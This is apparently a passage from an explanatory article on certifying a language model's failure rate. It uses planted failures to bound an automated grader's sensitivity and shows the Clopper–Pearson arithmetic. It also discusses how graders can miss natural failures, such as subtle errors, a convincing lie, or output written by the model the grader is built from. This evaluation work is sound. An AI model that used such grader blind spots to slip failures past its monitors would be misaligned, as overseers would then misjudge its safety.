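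### Planted failures

Generated cases can save far more labels if the tester uses them to measure the grader instead of the model. The tester already knows that planted failures are failures, so they can provide evidence for the grader's minimum sensitivity, which was only assumed in the previous section.

Suppose the tester prepares 17 planted failures, people confirm that each one really is a failure, and the grader flags all 17. If the grader's sensitivity on such cases is s, it catches all of them with probability s¹⁷. Solving

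s¹⁷ = 0.025

gives s = 80.5%, so the sensitivity is at least 80% with 97.5% confidence. *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics, gives the corresponding figure for 20 successes in 20 robot trials, which is 83.2%.

The grader then checks 100,000 real outputs and flags 200. People review all 200 and confirm 20 as failures. At 97.5% confidence, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the rate of flagged failures is 0.031%. Dividing by the minimum sensitivity gives

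0.0309% / 0.805 = 0.038%.

The model's total failure rate is therefore at most about 0.04%. Each of the two bounds has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the result holds with 95% confidence. It takes 217 human checks.

A direct test would need about 7,800 random outputs with no failures to reach the same bound. It would also be harder to pass, because a model that fails 0.02% of the time, the rate of confirmed failures in this example, would have only a 21% chance of producing 7,800 outputs with no failures.

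More planted failures help less and less:

| Planted failures, all caught | Minimum sensitivity | Bound on the total failure rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 48% | 0.065% |
| 17 | 80% | 0.038% |
| 50 | 93% | 0.033% |
| 100 | 96% | 0.032% |

If the grader missed one of the 17 planted failures, the minimum sensitivity would fall to 71% and the bound would rise to 0.043%. The planted failures also have to be independent. If all 17 are rewordings of one dangerous answer, they may amount to a single test, and passing one test shows only that the sensitivity is at least 2.5%.

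The planted failures can also test the reviewers. Suppose other people have already established that the 17 are failures, and the reviewers receive them mixed in with the 200 flagged outputs without knowing which are which. If the reviewers confirm all 17, the 80% figure applies to the grader and reviewers together, so the bound allows for real failures that the reviewers wrongly dismiss.

### If natural failures are harder to spot

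The calculation assumes that the grader catches natural failures at least as often as planted ones. Suppose it catches every planted failure but only 20% of the natural ones. Then it missed 80 failures in addition to the 20 confirmed, and the true failure rate is 0.1%, about two and a half times the bound, even though the 217 human checks would give the same results as if the assumption held.

There are good reasons to expect such a difference. People who write failures on purpose tend to write obvious ones. If a language model writes the planted failures and a version of the same model grades them, the grader may recognise its own phrasing. Failures from earlier models seem more realistic, but if the tester found them with the same grader, the grader is already known to catch them. The grader in Broadwater and Broadwater's study caught 76% of the failures in a sample of ordinary replies,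 which is below the 80% in this example.

A looser limit leaves more room for this kind of error. To certify that the failure rate is below 0.04%, the tester needs the grader to catch at least 77% of natural failures. For a limit of 0.1%, catching 31% is enough.

The tester can also plant several kinds of failure, such as subtle errors, failures in other languages and dangerous advice deep in a long conversation. Suppose the tester plants 17 failures of each of five kinds and commits to using the 80% minimum only if the grader catches all 85. If the grader's sensitivity to any one kind were below 80%, it would catch all 17 of that kind less than 2.5% of the time. The 80% minimum therefore holds for every kind, and for any mixture of them in real use. The minimum doesn't cover kinds of failure that nobody thought to plant, so it helps to ask people who didn't build the grader to write failures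 that might get past it.

If the 17 planted failures score far above the grader's threshold for a flag and the 20 natural ones only just exceed it, the planted failures were probably too easy to catch. People can then review the outputs that scored just below the threshold. If they find another 20 failures there, the grader has caught at most half of the known natural failures, and the bound based on 80% is no longer credible. Withdrawing a certificate for this reason can't increase the risk of wrongly certifying a model.

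Developers may find some natural failures without the grader, for example through user complaints. If users reported 30 failures and the grader had flagged only 18 of those outputs, its sensitivity to failures that users notice is probably closer to 60% than 80%. Complaints provide little evidence about failures that users don't notice, such as a convincing lie.

Labelling a random sample of unflagged outputs, as in the previous section, would work for every kind of failure. But in the example with 80 missed failures, people would have to label about 3,700 of these outputs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.
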